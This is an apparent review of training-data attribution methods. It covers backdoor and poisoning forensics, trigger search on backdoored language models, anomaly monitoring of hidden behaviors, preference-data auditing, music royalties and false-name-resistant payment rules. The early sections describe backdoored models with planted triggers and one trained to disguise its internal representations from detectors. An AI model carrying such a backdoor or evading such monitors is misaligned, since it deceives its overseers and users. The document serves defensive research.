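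Earlier work on tracing attacks met the same problem. In a 2022 study of what they called poison forensics, Shawn Shan and colleagues started from a mistake that a deployed model had already made. They grouped the training records by their effect on the parameters and repeatedly discarded groups that weren't needed to explain the mistake, until mainly the responsible records remained. In the same year, Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd tried to find the target of an attack as well as its source. They computed the influence of the training records on many test inputs and looked for inputs on which a few records had abnormally high influence. They also rescaled the gradients, because ordinary influence estimates gave too much weight to records with large losses. With their approach, the auditor doesn't need to recognize the bad behavior, but the affected input still has to be among those tested.

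### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who is worried about a particular behavior but doesn't know what triggers it can search for the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the model's parameters and a behavior of concern, such as complying with harmful requests, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. The triggers range from single words to topics and writing styles.

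Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods of searching for a prompt that produces the behavior. None recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A jailbreak would be a misleading query for an attribution audit, since it could point to records unrelated to the planted ones.

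A simple list search did much better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the behavior appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list. An auditor would have to include it by luck, and trying every ordered pair of 24,000 words would mean testing 576 million candidates.

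A failed search can still turn up signs of a backdoor. Many of the backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which Hughes and colleagues regard as a warning sign. But most of their models were trained on data that was 10% planted, and a smaller share might leave less trace.

### Comparing new inputs with trusted ones

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behavior can monitor the model in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapts influence functions to do this without training data. The method requires the model and a small set of trusted examples, which are inputs the model is known to handle normally. For each new input, it measures how much the model's answer depends on the same parameters as its answers to the trusted examples.

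1. Shift the model's parameters slightly and at random many times, staying near their finished values.
2. Each time, record the loss on every trusted example and on the model's own answer to the new input.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, then average.

For a new input $x$ with answer $\hat y$ and $n$ trusted examples $z_i$, the score is

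$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_\theta\big(L(z_i,\theta),\; L(x,\hat y,\theta)\big)$$

If the model handles the new input in the usual way, its losses on that input rise and fall with its losses on the trusted examples. A low score means the model's answer depends on something it doesn't use for the trusted examples.

Keenan and colleagues attribute this to curvature. A hidden behavior has to leave normal performance intact, so it tends to depend on directions in which the trusted loss is nearly flat. If they are right, heavy damping and compression are an even greater concern, because they lose information from those directions.

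On fine-tuned language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. One backdoor had no fixed trigger word and responded to a description of the user's job, and the best of four methods based on internal representations reached 0.76 on it. The new method also perfectly separated the triggered inputs of another model, which had extra training to make its representations look normal.

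Results on image models depended on how much of the training data was planted. Keenan and colleagues used a score that is 1 for a perfect defense and 0.5 for one that changes nothing. With 5% planted data, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93. With 0.1%, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Part of the drop may be because the backdoors were weaker, which left the defense less to remove. Even 0.1% is about 600 times the share of planted data used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model.

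This monitoring flags inputs, not training records, so it can't identify a contributor. But an auditor could use a flagged input and the model's answer to it as the missing query for an attribution method, which would then rank the training data. The monitor can flag the trigger only if someone enters it while the monitor is running.

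## Auditing human preference data

In preference data, contributors state what they want. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. Developers use these choices to rank chatbots and to train reward models, usually with the same formula for both.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Each competitor $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

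$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring side a 52.5% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the best-known chatbot leaderboard, enter a prompt and vote on the answers of two chatbots. The site fits one score per chatbot to these votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The model is a logistic regression with few parameters, the setting where influence functions work best.

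In a reward model, the competitors are answers, and a neural network $r$ computes each answer's score from its text. For a prompt $x$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

All answers share the network's parameters, so one comparison also changes the scores of answers that no rater has seen.

### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. They applied AMIP to the gap between the top two models, then confirmed each reversal by refitting the leaderboard without the chosen votes. Searching about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

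Removing two votes (0.003%) from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker chatbots, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena. One user had asked how to package Python classes, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects. The researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer each time.

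The Bradley-Terry model uses only each matchup and its winner. Any other loss to the same opponent would have had the same influence, so these two users were not unusually powerful.

The site also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which chatbots share first place if no other chatbot is clearly better. For leaderboards with human judges, the table shows how many removals changed each ranking.

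| Leaderboard | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

MT-bench was much more stable than the others. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it has 80 carefully designed questions and 58 expert judges, mostly graduate students. The judges' expertise can't be the whole reason, because the ranking was also fairly stable when a language model did the judging (40 removals out of 2,400). MT-bench also compares only six chatbots, which may simply differ more in performance.

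These counts are upper limits on the smallest set that would work, because AMIP can miss votes that mask each other and the researchers didn't try the slower greedy search.

Removing data at random changes the rankings far less. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

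### Why close scores make a ranking sensitive

A rough calculation shows what two votes can do. Suppose the second-placed chatbot has taken part in $n$ votes and trails by $\Delta$. Let $v$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over its votes, where $p$ is its predicted chance of winning. If the other scores stay fixed, removing a loss that it had a chance $s$ of winning raises its score by about $s/(nv)$. The number of removals needed to take the lead is therefore about

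$$k \approx \frac{n\,v\,\Delta}{s}$$

With 4,000 votes, $v = 0.2$ and $s = 0.9$, each removal changes the lead by about 0.0011. Two removals can then reverse a lead of at most 0.0022. With a lead that size, the leader would beat its rival 50.06% of the time. Reversing a lead of 0.1 would take about 89 removals.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem, because doubling $n$ doubles $k$ and leaves the share of votes that decides the order unchanged. Huang and colleagues confirmed the role of the gap by deleting every vote that involved the second-placed chatbot. Changing the leader then took 38 removals, and 63 after they also deleted the third to fifth chatbots. The same pattern appears in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

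These results don't show that two votes could change a trained model. A negligible difference in scores can change which entry ranks first, but a reward model passes the scores themselves on to training. A shift of 0.002 in an answer's score would barely alter how strongly training favors that answer. A few records can change a trained model, as the 250 planted documents did, but those documents all taught the same unusual pattern, and nothing in the ordinary text contradicted it.

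### Flipped labels in a reward model

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on reward models. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human judgments about which of two assistant answers is more helpful. They planted biased labels among these comparisons and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B.

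The researchers planted two kinds of bias in separate experiments. For length bias, they picked a fifth of the comparisons and made the longer answer the winner, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. For sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user, they had two language models rate the answers, then reversed 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic answer.

The behavior measure was the loss on a validation set, a separate group of comparisons that represents good judgment. The set for length bias held 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and the set for sycophancy held 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic one. A training comparison got a high score if giving it more weight would raise the validation loss.

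To make this practical, Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Scoring 100,000 comparisons took 11 hours, compared with 29 for DataInf, the method they started from, and the results were about equally accurate.

The table compares influence functions with the best of four simpler detectors, which used the reward model's uncertainty or its internal representations.

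| Planted bias | AUROC, influence | AUROC, best simpler detector | AUPRC, influence | AUPRC, chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.800 | 0.616 | 0.237 | 0.066 |
| Sycophancy | 0.711 | 0.585 | 0.121 | 0.042 |

Influence functions also outperformed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers asked to pick the more helpful answer in each pair. But a single flagged label is not enough evidence that a contributor did anything wrong, because catching 80% of the labels reversed for length would also mean flagging a third of the others. In 15,000 comparisons, the method would flag about 790 reversed labels and 4,700 ordinary ones.

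The researchers then looked for suspect labels in the original data, without planting any errors. Four people, including two of the researchers, judged the 100 comparisons that scored highest for length bias, without seeing the original labels. They preferred the answer originally labeled as worse in 47 cases, agreed with the label in 38 and called 15 ties. Among 100 random comparisons, they preferred the answer labeled as worse in only 13.

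For sycophancy, new judges rejected 55 of the top 100 labels and 33 of a random 100. Min and colleagues call all the rejected labels "mislabeled", but the high rate in the random sample surely reflects some ordinary disagreement.

### Whose preferences are the standard

Which labels look wrong depends on the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced theirs with comparisons in which people had preferred the longer answer, the AUROC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, meaning that the reversed labels now ranked below ordinary ones about 80% of the time. Both validation sets contained real human choices from the same collection.

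Whether a vote counts as harmful depends on the validation set, not on the rater's honesty. Suppose a reward model has a single parameter $\theta$ and scores an answer as $\theta$ times its length. A vote for a longer answer pushes $\theta$ up. If the validation set favors short answers, a higher $\theta$ raises the loss on that set, so the vote counts as harmful. If the validation set favors long answers, the same vote counts as helpful.

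An auditor can't tell from an influence score why a rater chose an answer, because the preference record doesn't include the reason. One rater may sincerely prefer long answers, another may click on the longer one without reading, and a third may be trying to spoil the model. If all three choose the same answer in the same pair, their records are identical and get the same influence score. To tell a misreport from a minority view, an auditor needs other evidence, such as the rater's explanation or their answers to repeated questions.

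"Correcting" the high-scoring labels therefore moves the reward model toward the chosen standard. Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, then retrained the reward model. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human choice.

| Training labels | People chose the shorter answer | People chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
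| After reversing the top 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

The researchers suggest that the reversals also removed bias that was already in the data. Performance rose above what the original labels produced on short answers but fell below it on long ones, which could also be a sign of overcorrection. The reward models were poor to begin with. Even the model trained on the original labels agreed with people only about 49% of the time when the two columns are weighted by number of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

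Using an expert as the standard is easier to justify. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who could label only 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labeled 8,218. Both judged answers by a weighted sum of human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice's weights rewarded correctness most and penalized verbosity, which Bob's weights rewarded. The researchers corrected Bob as follows.

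1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Score each of his labels by its influence on the loss on Alice's comparisons.
3. Treat the more harmful half as mistakes and the rest as correct.
4. Find the weights that best separate the two halves, and give them to Bob.

Averaged over five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points from 73%. The reward model's accuracy on Alice's comparisons rose by only 2.2 points. About 50 of her labels were enough to correct Bob's weights.

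Bob was simulated, and a real rater couldn't adopt new weights so neatly. The two simulated labelers also agreed on how correct or verbose each answer was, and differed only in how much weight they gave those qualities. The method would move Bob toward Alice just as well if they merely had different tastes.

Developers often select raters who agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. OpenAI was likely to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This test is sensible if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but if they are meant to represent the public, it excludes some of the people the developer needs to hear from.

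### Scoring individual raters

Other researchers score raters instead of labels, usually without influence functions. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out. A common extension gives each rater $a$ a parameter $\beta_a$:

$$P(a \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta_a\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

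A rater with a large $\beta_a$ nearly always picks the answer with the higher shared score, while one with $\beta_a = 0$ picks at random. But we can't tell from $\beta_a$ alone why a rater departs from the shared scores. If the majority likes long answers, a rater who always picks the most accurate one might agree with the majority half the time and get the same $\beta_a$ as a rater who picks at random.

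*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table for each rater, showing how often they give each response when the "true" preference is a win for one side, a win for the other, or a tie. The method infers the true preferences from everyone's votes, uses them to update the tables, and repeats. A rater's reliability is the average of the table's diagonal entries, which show how often the rater's response matches each inferred preference.

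Suppose seven raters always prefer the more detailed answer and three always prefer the more concise one. The method would normally infer that the detailed answer is better every time, giving the seven a reliability of 1 and the three a reliability of 0. The tables for those three would show them as always wrong, so each of their votes for a concise answer would count as further evidence for the detailed one.

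*Finding the Signal in the Spam* also learns rewards and worker reliability together. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of image generators, explicitly treats noisy labels as part of minority preferences and adjusts training toward the general public. This approach may suit a product for the average user, but it gives an auditor no way to separate mistakes from dissent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which studies how to monitor and pay raters, explains that there is no correct label to check raters against because they really do differ.

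Auditors can compare each rater's answers with that rater's other answers, which avoids the need for a consensus. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much a person's answers change with time, wording or the order of the options, and distinguishes this inconsistency from a stable view that others don't share. This keeps raters who consistently hold a minority view from being dismissed as careless. It can't expose deliberate misreporting, though, because a dishonest rater can be consistent.

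Reliability is also different from influence. A perfectly reliable rater may have little influence if other raters express the same preferences, while a less reliable rater may have more because no one else judges a certain kind of answer.

### From the reward model to the final model

An influence score on a reward model measures a rater's effect on that model, but not on the chatbot that people use. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A rater could change scores only for answers that the chatbot never gives, or a small change in scores could have a growing effect as the chatbot learns to exploit it.

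Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, trace bad answers back through both stages. They find comparisons that lie close to the bad answer in the reward model's internal representations and whose weighted average approximates it. They then train the reward model in reverse on those comparisons to undo their effect, and fine-tune the chatbot with the altered reward model.

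Liu and colleagues tried this on four combinations of model and task, with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. On prompts that the original chatbots had answered badly, a separate reward model and GPT-4 preferred the new answers 69% to 81% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that they had found the right comparisons. But the method chooses comparisons by resemblance, and the extra fine-tuning targeted the same prompts that the chatbots had answered badly. Unlearning random comparisons in the same way would show how much the choice mattered.

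*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) studies only the second stage. It scores the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning and discards those with a negative influence, which were about half of the answers in a test on reducing toxic language. Because the answers come from the model, the scores don't measure any individual rater's influence.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, use this shortcut to calculate Shapley values for whole sources of preference data. If training on each source reaches its exact optimum, and the developer trains on one source after another, the sources' effects on an answer's log-probability simply add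 up:

$$\log \pi_S(y|x) = \log \pi_0(y|x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x)\big] + c(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_i$ is the model trained on source $i$ alone, and $\pi_S$ is the model trained on all the sources in $S$. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer the model is most likely to give. With nine sources, an auditor needs nine training runs instead of 511.

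Real training stops short of the optimum, so Tamine and colleagues checked the formula on four small language models. Its errors were at most twice the difference between repeated runs on the same data. The researchers then valued the nine sources by how highly three reward models scored the resulting answers. Largely the same sources helped under all three reward models, and most sources taken from the FLAN collection had values near zero.

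If two sources held identical comparisons, the formula would count their effect twice, because training on them in turn would apply it twice. A developer who mixed all the data in one run would get the effect only once. The nine sources also differed in where their prompts came from, but the same AI model judged the answers in all of them.

None of these methods measures how one rater's comparisons changed the final chatbot. A direct test would be to remove all of that rater's comparisons and retrain both the reward model and the chatbot. If the rater supplied a few hundred ordinary comparisons among many thousands, noise between training runs would probably hide the difference. It makes more sense to remove a whole group of raters who share an unusual preference and see what the model loses without them.

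## Holding contributors to account

A developer might use an audit to decide how much to pay contributors, to exclude one from the next model, or to accuse someone of tampering. Payment requires an accurate measure of how much influence each contributor had, not just a ranking. Exclusion requires evidence that the model would behave better without the contributor's records. An accusation also requires evidence of intent, which influence scores can't provide.

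### What to keep from training

While building a model, a developer has to save most of what an audit will need. The most basic item is a list of which contributor supplied each record, and often nobody has kept one. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a post from July 2026, points out that the training examples that most shaped an output are unlikely to carry information about their authors. An auditor could find the influential records and still not know whom to pay or question. If three contributors send the same text and the developer keeps only one copy during data cleaning, the list should still name all three.

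Gradient methods need the model's parameters and the training records. Checkpoints add information that the finished model may no longer contain, which probably helped TracIn find the planted science questions. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so 20 fit on an ordinary hard drive. To replay the training run exactly, an auditor also needs the training code, the order of the records, the random seeds and the optimizer's internal state.

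Someone also has to be able to retrain the model without a given contributor. No developer should exclude or accuse a contributor without running this test. For payments, testing everyone would usually cost too much, but a developer could pick a random sample of contributors, retrain without each one, and check whether their scores were about right.

### Auditing from outside

Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders see the parameters. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied what an outside auditor can do instead. Their auditor trains a proxy model on the same data and computes TRAK scores from it. The researchers varied what the auditor knows about the real model's design and whether the auditor can query the model. They then retrained the real model on 50 random subsets of the data and calculated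 the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

| Real model | Proxy | Proxy's relative size | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.5 | 0.45 |
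| | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| | TinyStories GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that a proxy works if it has the same type of architecture as the real model, even if it differs in size. This slightly overstates how well such proxies work. ResNet-18 and the nine-layer music model are closely related to the models they stood in for, yet both did much worse than an exact match. An auditor who knows only the general type of model can't be sure of choosing a good proxy.

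Being able to query the real model hardly helped. The researchers trained some proxies to imitate the real model's outputs as well as to fit the data. The imitation succeeded, but two models can give similar outputs and still have quite different gradients. The LDS rose only from 0.324 to 0.332 for ResNet-9 and fell from 0.458 to 0.456 for the music model.

Scores computed from GPT-2 before it was fine-tuned on the records had an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for scores computed afterward. The earlier scores are useful for choosing data because they can predict which records would matter to a model of this kind. But they come from a model that had never trained on those records, so they aren't evidence of what happened in the particular model that a company released. The researchers note that the LDS can't test explanations of one specific trained model.

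In all these experiments, the auditor had the complete training data. The researchers defend this assumption partly by pointing to disclosure laws such as the EU's AI Act. But the Act requires only a summary of the training content, and according to Creative Commons, developers may redact details that they can justify as trade secrets. California's law also requires a summary of the datasets. Nobody can compute a record's influence from a summary. Without the data, an outsider can at most test whether a particular record was probably in the training set.

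An outside auditor can do a full audit independently only if the developer has published the model's parameters, data and training code. For a commercial model, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation. The developer could run the calculations on its own machines while the auditor chooses the behavior measure, the contributors to remove and the random control groups.

### Royalties for generated music

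Music companies are starting to use attribution to divide money. In September 2025, the Swedish rights society STIM licensed its members' songs to Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that generates music. Desmarais (2025) reported that the license covers 100,000 artists and that Songfox will use technology from the company Sureel to trace each generated song to human-made works.

STIM splits the payment for training equally among all licensed works. It divides the payment for generated songs among the works that influenced them, as measured by an attribution company such as Sureel. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM pays according to how the service used the works in its training data. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially requires monthly analyses from licensees so that it can evaluate the technology.

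CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, is more confident than STIM. Its *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* presents the license as a way to trace each output to the works that influenced it and to audit revenue in real time. STIM's caution fits the research better. CISAC also emphasizes that the attribution company, Sureel, is a neutral third party, but in June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to acquire it. The business that calculates the attribution scores would then belong to a record company that could earn royalties from them.

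Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse as promising to track influence inside the model, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide pay contributors according to their share of the dataset. In July 2026, Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* reported that Canada's rights society SOCAN would work with Musical AI to develop tools for consent, attribution and reporting, with payment to follow.

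Some products measure only similarity. The Korean start-up Neutune, for example, scans generated tracks for source recordings. Its chief executive considers the technology ready and sees consent and licensing as the unsolved problems (Pyo, 2026, *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking*), but the scan measures how closely a track resembles a recording, not how much the recording influenced it. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its own tool has this limit. The tool shows users the training songs most similar to a generated one, and the 26 people who tried it liked it very much. It's a good way to discover related music, but it isn't a basis for royalties that depend on influence.

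Similarity scores can differ widely from scores meant to measure influence. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) at Sony AI compared the two on a model trained on 115,000 tracks. To avoid unlearning every training track separately, they made the model unlearn a generated track, then measured how much worse it became at predicting each training track. The training tracks with the largest declines should be the ones that most influenced the generated track. Over 16 generated tracks, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.46 with one standard measure of musical similarity and 0.32 with another. The highest correlation, 0.56, was with a similarity measure based on the model's own internal representations. Choi and colleagues didn't retrain the model with any tracks left out, so their experiment can't show which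 scores come closest to realized influence.

They also found an error that could have misdirected payments. The model processes two minutes of audio at a time, with silence filling the rest of shorter tracks. When they unlearned a training track as a test, that track should have been the most affected, but on average it ranked about 6,600th. For short tracks, the model had mostly unlearned silence. When they ignored the silence during unlearning, the test tracks ranked first. Even with this fix, scoring one generated track takes about 40 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s, far too much for a service that generates songs on demand.

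### Paying for a noisy score

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution for a creator's whole catalog, the level that matters for payment. They retrained music models, leaving out one catalog at a time, and compared the results with attribution scores. One experiment used recordings from 22 catalogs, and the other used written melodies and harmonies from 100.

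They summarize a score's quality as its informativeness, the slope of a line that predicts the true contribution $a$ from the measured score $\hat a$:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, a)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)}$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is 1 if the score is exact and 0 if it is pure noise. They then consider a contract that combines a fixed fee with a royalty proportional to the score. A higher royalty rate ties pay more closely to contribution, but it also makes the creator's income vary more with the noise. Balancing these two effects gives a rate of $\mathcal{I}/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\alpha$ measures how much the creator dislikes unpredictable income. If noise accounts for nine-tenths of the variation in the score, $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.1, so a creator with an $\alpha$ of 2 should get a rate of 5% instead of the 50% that would apply if the score were exact.

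The scores were so noisy that a fixed fee was best for nearly all creators. For 6 of the 22 catalogs of recordings, the EK-FAC slope was negative, so a royalty would have paid those creators more when they contributed less. Two methods could also rank creators in much the same order but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. If a method inflated every score by the same factor, the error would cancel out when a fixed pool of money was divided in proportion to the scores, but it would inflate royalties based on the scores themselves.

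The case for royalties also assumes that pay should follow contribution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a company that cares only about its own profit would pay creators a fixed fee however accurate the contribution scores were, because royalties would require it to compensate them for the risk of variable income.

### Most of the people flagged may be innocent

Errors in payment can average out over many songs, but a wrongful accusation falls on one person. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 contributors are manipulating a model. An audit flags 95% of manipulators and only 1% of honest contributors, which is better than most of the detection results on planted records would suggest for a real dataset. The expected numbers are

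$$5 \times 0.95 = 4.75 \text{ guilty}, \qquad 9{,}995 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ innocent}$$

The audit flags about 105 people, of whom about 5 are manipulators. A flagged person has a 4.5% chance of being a manipulator, compared with 0.05% for a contributor picked at random. The audit is therefore useful, but its evidence is far too weak to justify punishing people.

The result depends heavily on how common manipulation is, which an auditor seldom knows. If 500 of the contributors were manipulators, the same audit would flag 475 of them and 95 innocent people, so 83% of those flagged would be guilty.

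With 5 manipulators, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 2,100 for half of the people flagged to be guilty. Verifying a rate that low would be hard, because an auditor would need to test about 6,300 contributors known to be honest, and flag none of them, to be 95% confident of it.

Running a second audit on the 105 people would help if its errors were independent of the first audit's. With the same error rates, it would flag an average of 4.5 guilty people and 1 innocent one. But two gradient methods are likely to make the same mistakes, and very different methods often disagree.

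A removal test provides better evidence, and the auditor can start with a single training run that leaves out all 105 contributors instead of 105 separate runs. If the behavior remains, removing these people doesn't solve the problem, and the auditor has no case against any of them yet. If it disappears, the auditor can retrain with each contributor added back alone. This finds anyone whose records are enough to produce the behavior, including two contributors with duplicate records, who would both be cleared if the auditor removed one person at a time. It misses people whose records produce the behavior only in combination, so the auditor may also need to add some back in groups.

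### Penalties and deterrence

An audit can also discourage manipulation before it happens. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard argument in 1968. Someone who weighs only average gains and losses will not commit an offense if the chance of punishment $p$, multiplied by the penalty $F$, exceeds the gain $G$:

$$pF > G$$

Becker's condition suggests that a developer can make up for weak detection with heavier penalties. If manipulation would earn a contributor 1,000 dollars and the chance of punishment is 95%, a penalty above 1,053 dollars is enough to deter it. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 dollars.

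An audit with false alarms changes the calculation, because honesty no longer guarantees safety. Let $d$ be the chance that a manipulator is punished and $f$ the chance that an honest contributor is. The manipulator expects to gain $G - dF$, while the honest contributor expects to lose $fF$. Honesty is the better choice only if

$$(d-f)\,F > G$$

If the developer in the earlier example fined everyone the audit flags, the fine would have to exceed 1,064 dollars, only slightly more than before. But about 100 honest contributors would pay it, for a total of roughly 106,000 dollars, while the manipulators would pay about 5,000. Heavier fines would make this worse, and honest contributors might leave.

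Punishing only people whose influence a removal test confirms may be worthwhile, because far fewer innocent people would suffer, though some manipulators would escape. A test that confirmed half of the flagged manipulators and no honest contributors would lower a manipulator's chance of punishment to 47.5% and raise the necessary penalty to 2,105 dollars.

Developers can't always impose the penalty given by the formula. If they can withhold only a rater's last $200 of pay, they can't deter a rater who stands to gain $1,000, even with perfect detection. Holding payments until after the audit would increase the amount they can withhold. Someone who plants a backdoor may expect to gain far more from using it than any contributor earns, so developers also have to rely on screening and limits on data from untrusted sources.

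Deterrence also fails if a manipulator can look like everyone else, for example by spreading planted documents across many accounts. Then $d-f$ is close to zero, and no realistic penalty is large enough.

### One contributor under several names

Once scores determine pay, contributors have a reason to raise their scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed in experiments with images and text that contributors can inflate their measured share severalfold. Even the Shapley value can reward people for using false names.

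*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a simple example to prove that no payment rule can always pay each account its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable. In the example, contributors A and B are both essential to a model worth 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A divides the same data between two accounts, the model now needs three accounts. Each account gets 1/3, so A collects 2/3 without supplying any new data.

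Other rules have different weaknesses. In a simulation with eight contributors who each supplied 60 records, the researchers measured manipulation gain, the manipulator's total pay divided by what they would have earned honestly. A gain of 1 means the manipulation did not change their pay.

| Payment rule | Splitting records among three names | Duplicating records under two names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per name | 2.40 | 2.39 |
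| Equal pay per record | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value of each name | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Shapley value of clusters, using similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of clusters, using true ownership | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Equal pay per record makes splitting pointless but rewards copying. STIM's equal payment per work for training could have the same weakness if STIM didn't check registrations for duplicates. Leave-one-out payments were unstable with both splitting and copying and tended to fall, because a removed record can look worthless when a copy of it remains.

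The last two rows use the researchers' own method, the quotient semivalue, which computes a semivalue for each cluster of related records instead of for each account name. Semivalues are a family of averages over subsets that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

1. Link records that appear to belong together because they are identical, very similar, or from the same source or owner. Records linked directly or through a chain form a cluster.
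2. Reduce the duplicates in each cluster to a single copy.
3. Compute the semivalue of each cluster.
4. Divide each cluster's pay among the names that supplied it.

Copies then add nothing, and duplicating earns 0.96 times honest pay, down from 1.74. But similarity can't link accounts that hold different records from the same owner, so splitting still earns 1.61 times honest pay. That figure fell to 1.00 only when the simulation supplied the true owners.

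Linking records too readily can increase the gain from manipulation. If the method wrongly clusters an honest contributor with a manipulator who uses three names, and every name gets an equal share, the manipulator takes three-quarters of the cluster's pay instead of half. When Burnat and Davidson set the rate of false links to 40%, the gain reached 2.46, higher than with no clustering. Dividing the pay by the number of distinct records roughly halved the effect.

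The right similarity threshold also depends on the data, so a developer would have to calibrate it for each kind. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, thresholds of 0.90 or above stopped duplication in a set of photographs. In news articles, 0.90 or below worked, while 0.95 left the gain at 1.78. These tests involved only four contributors with 50 records each.

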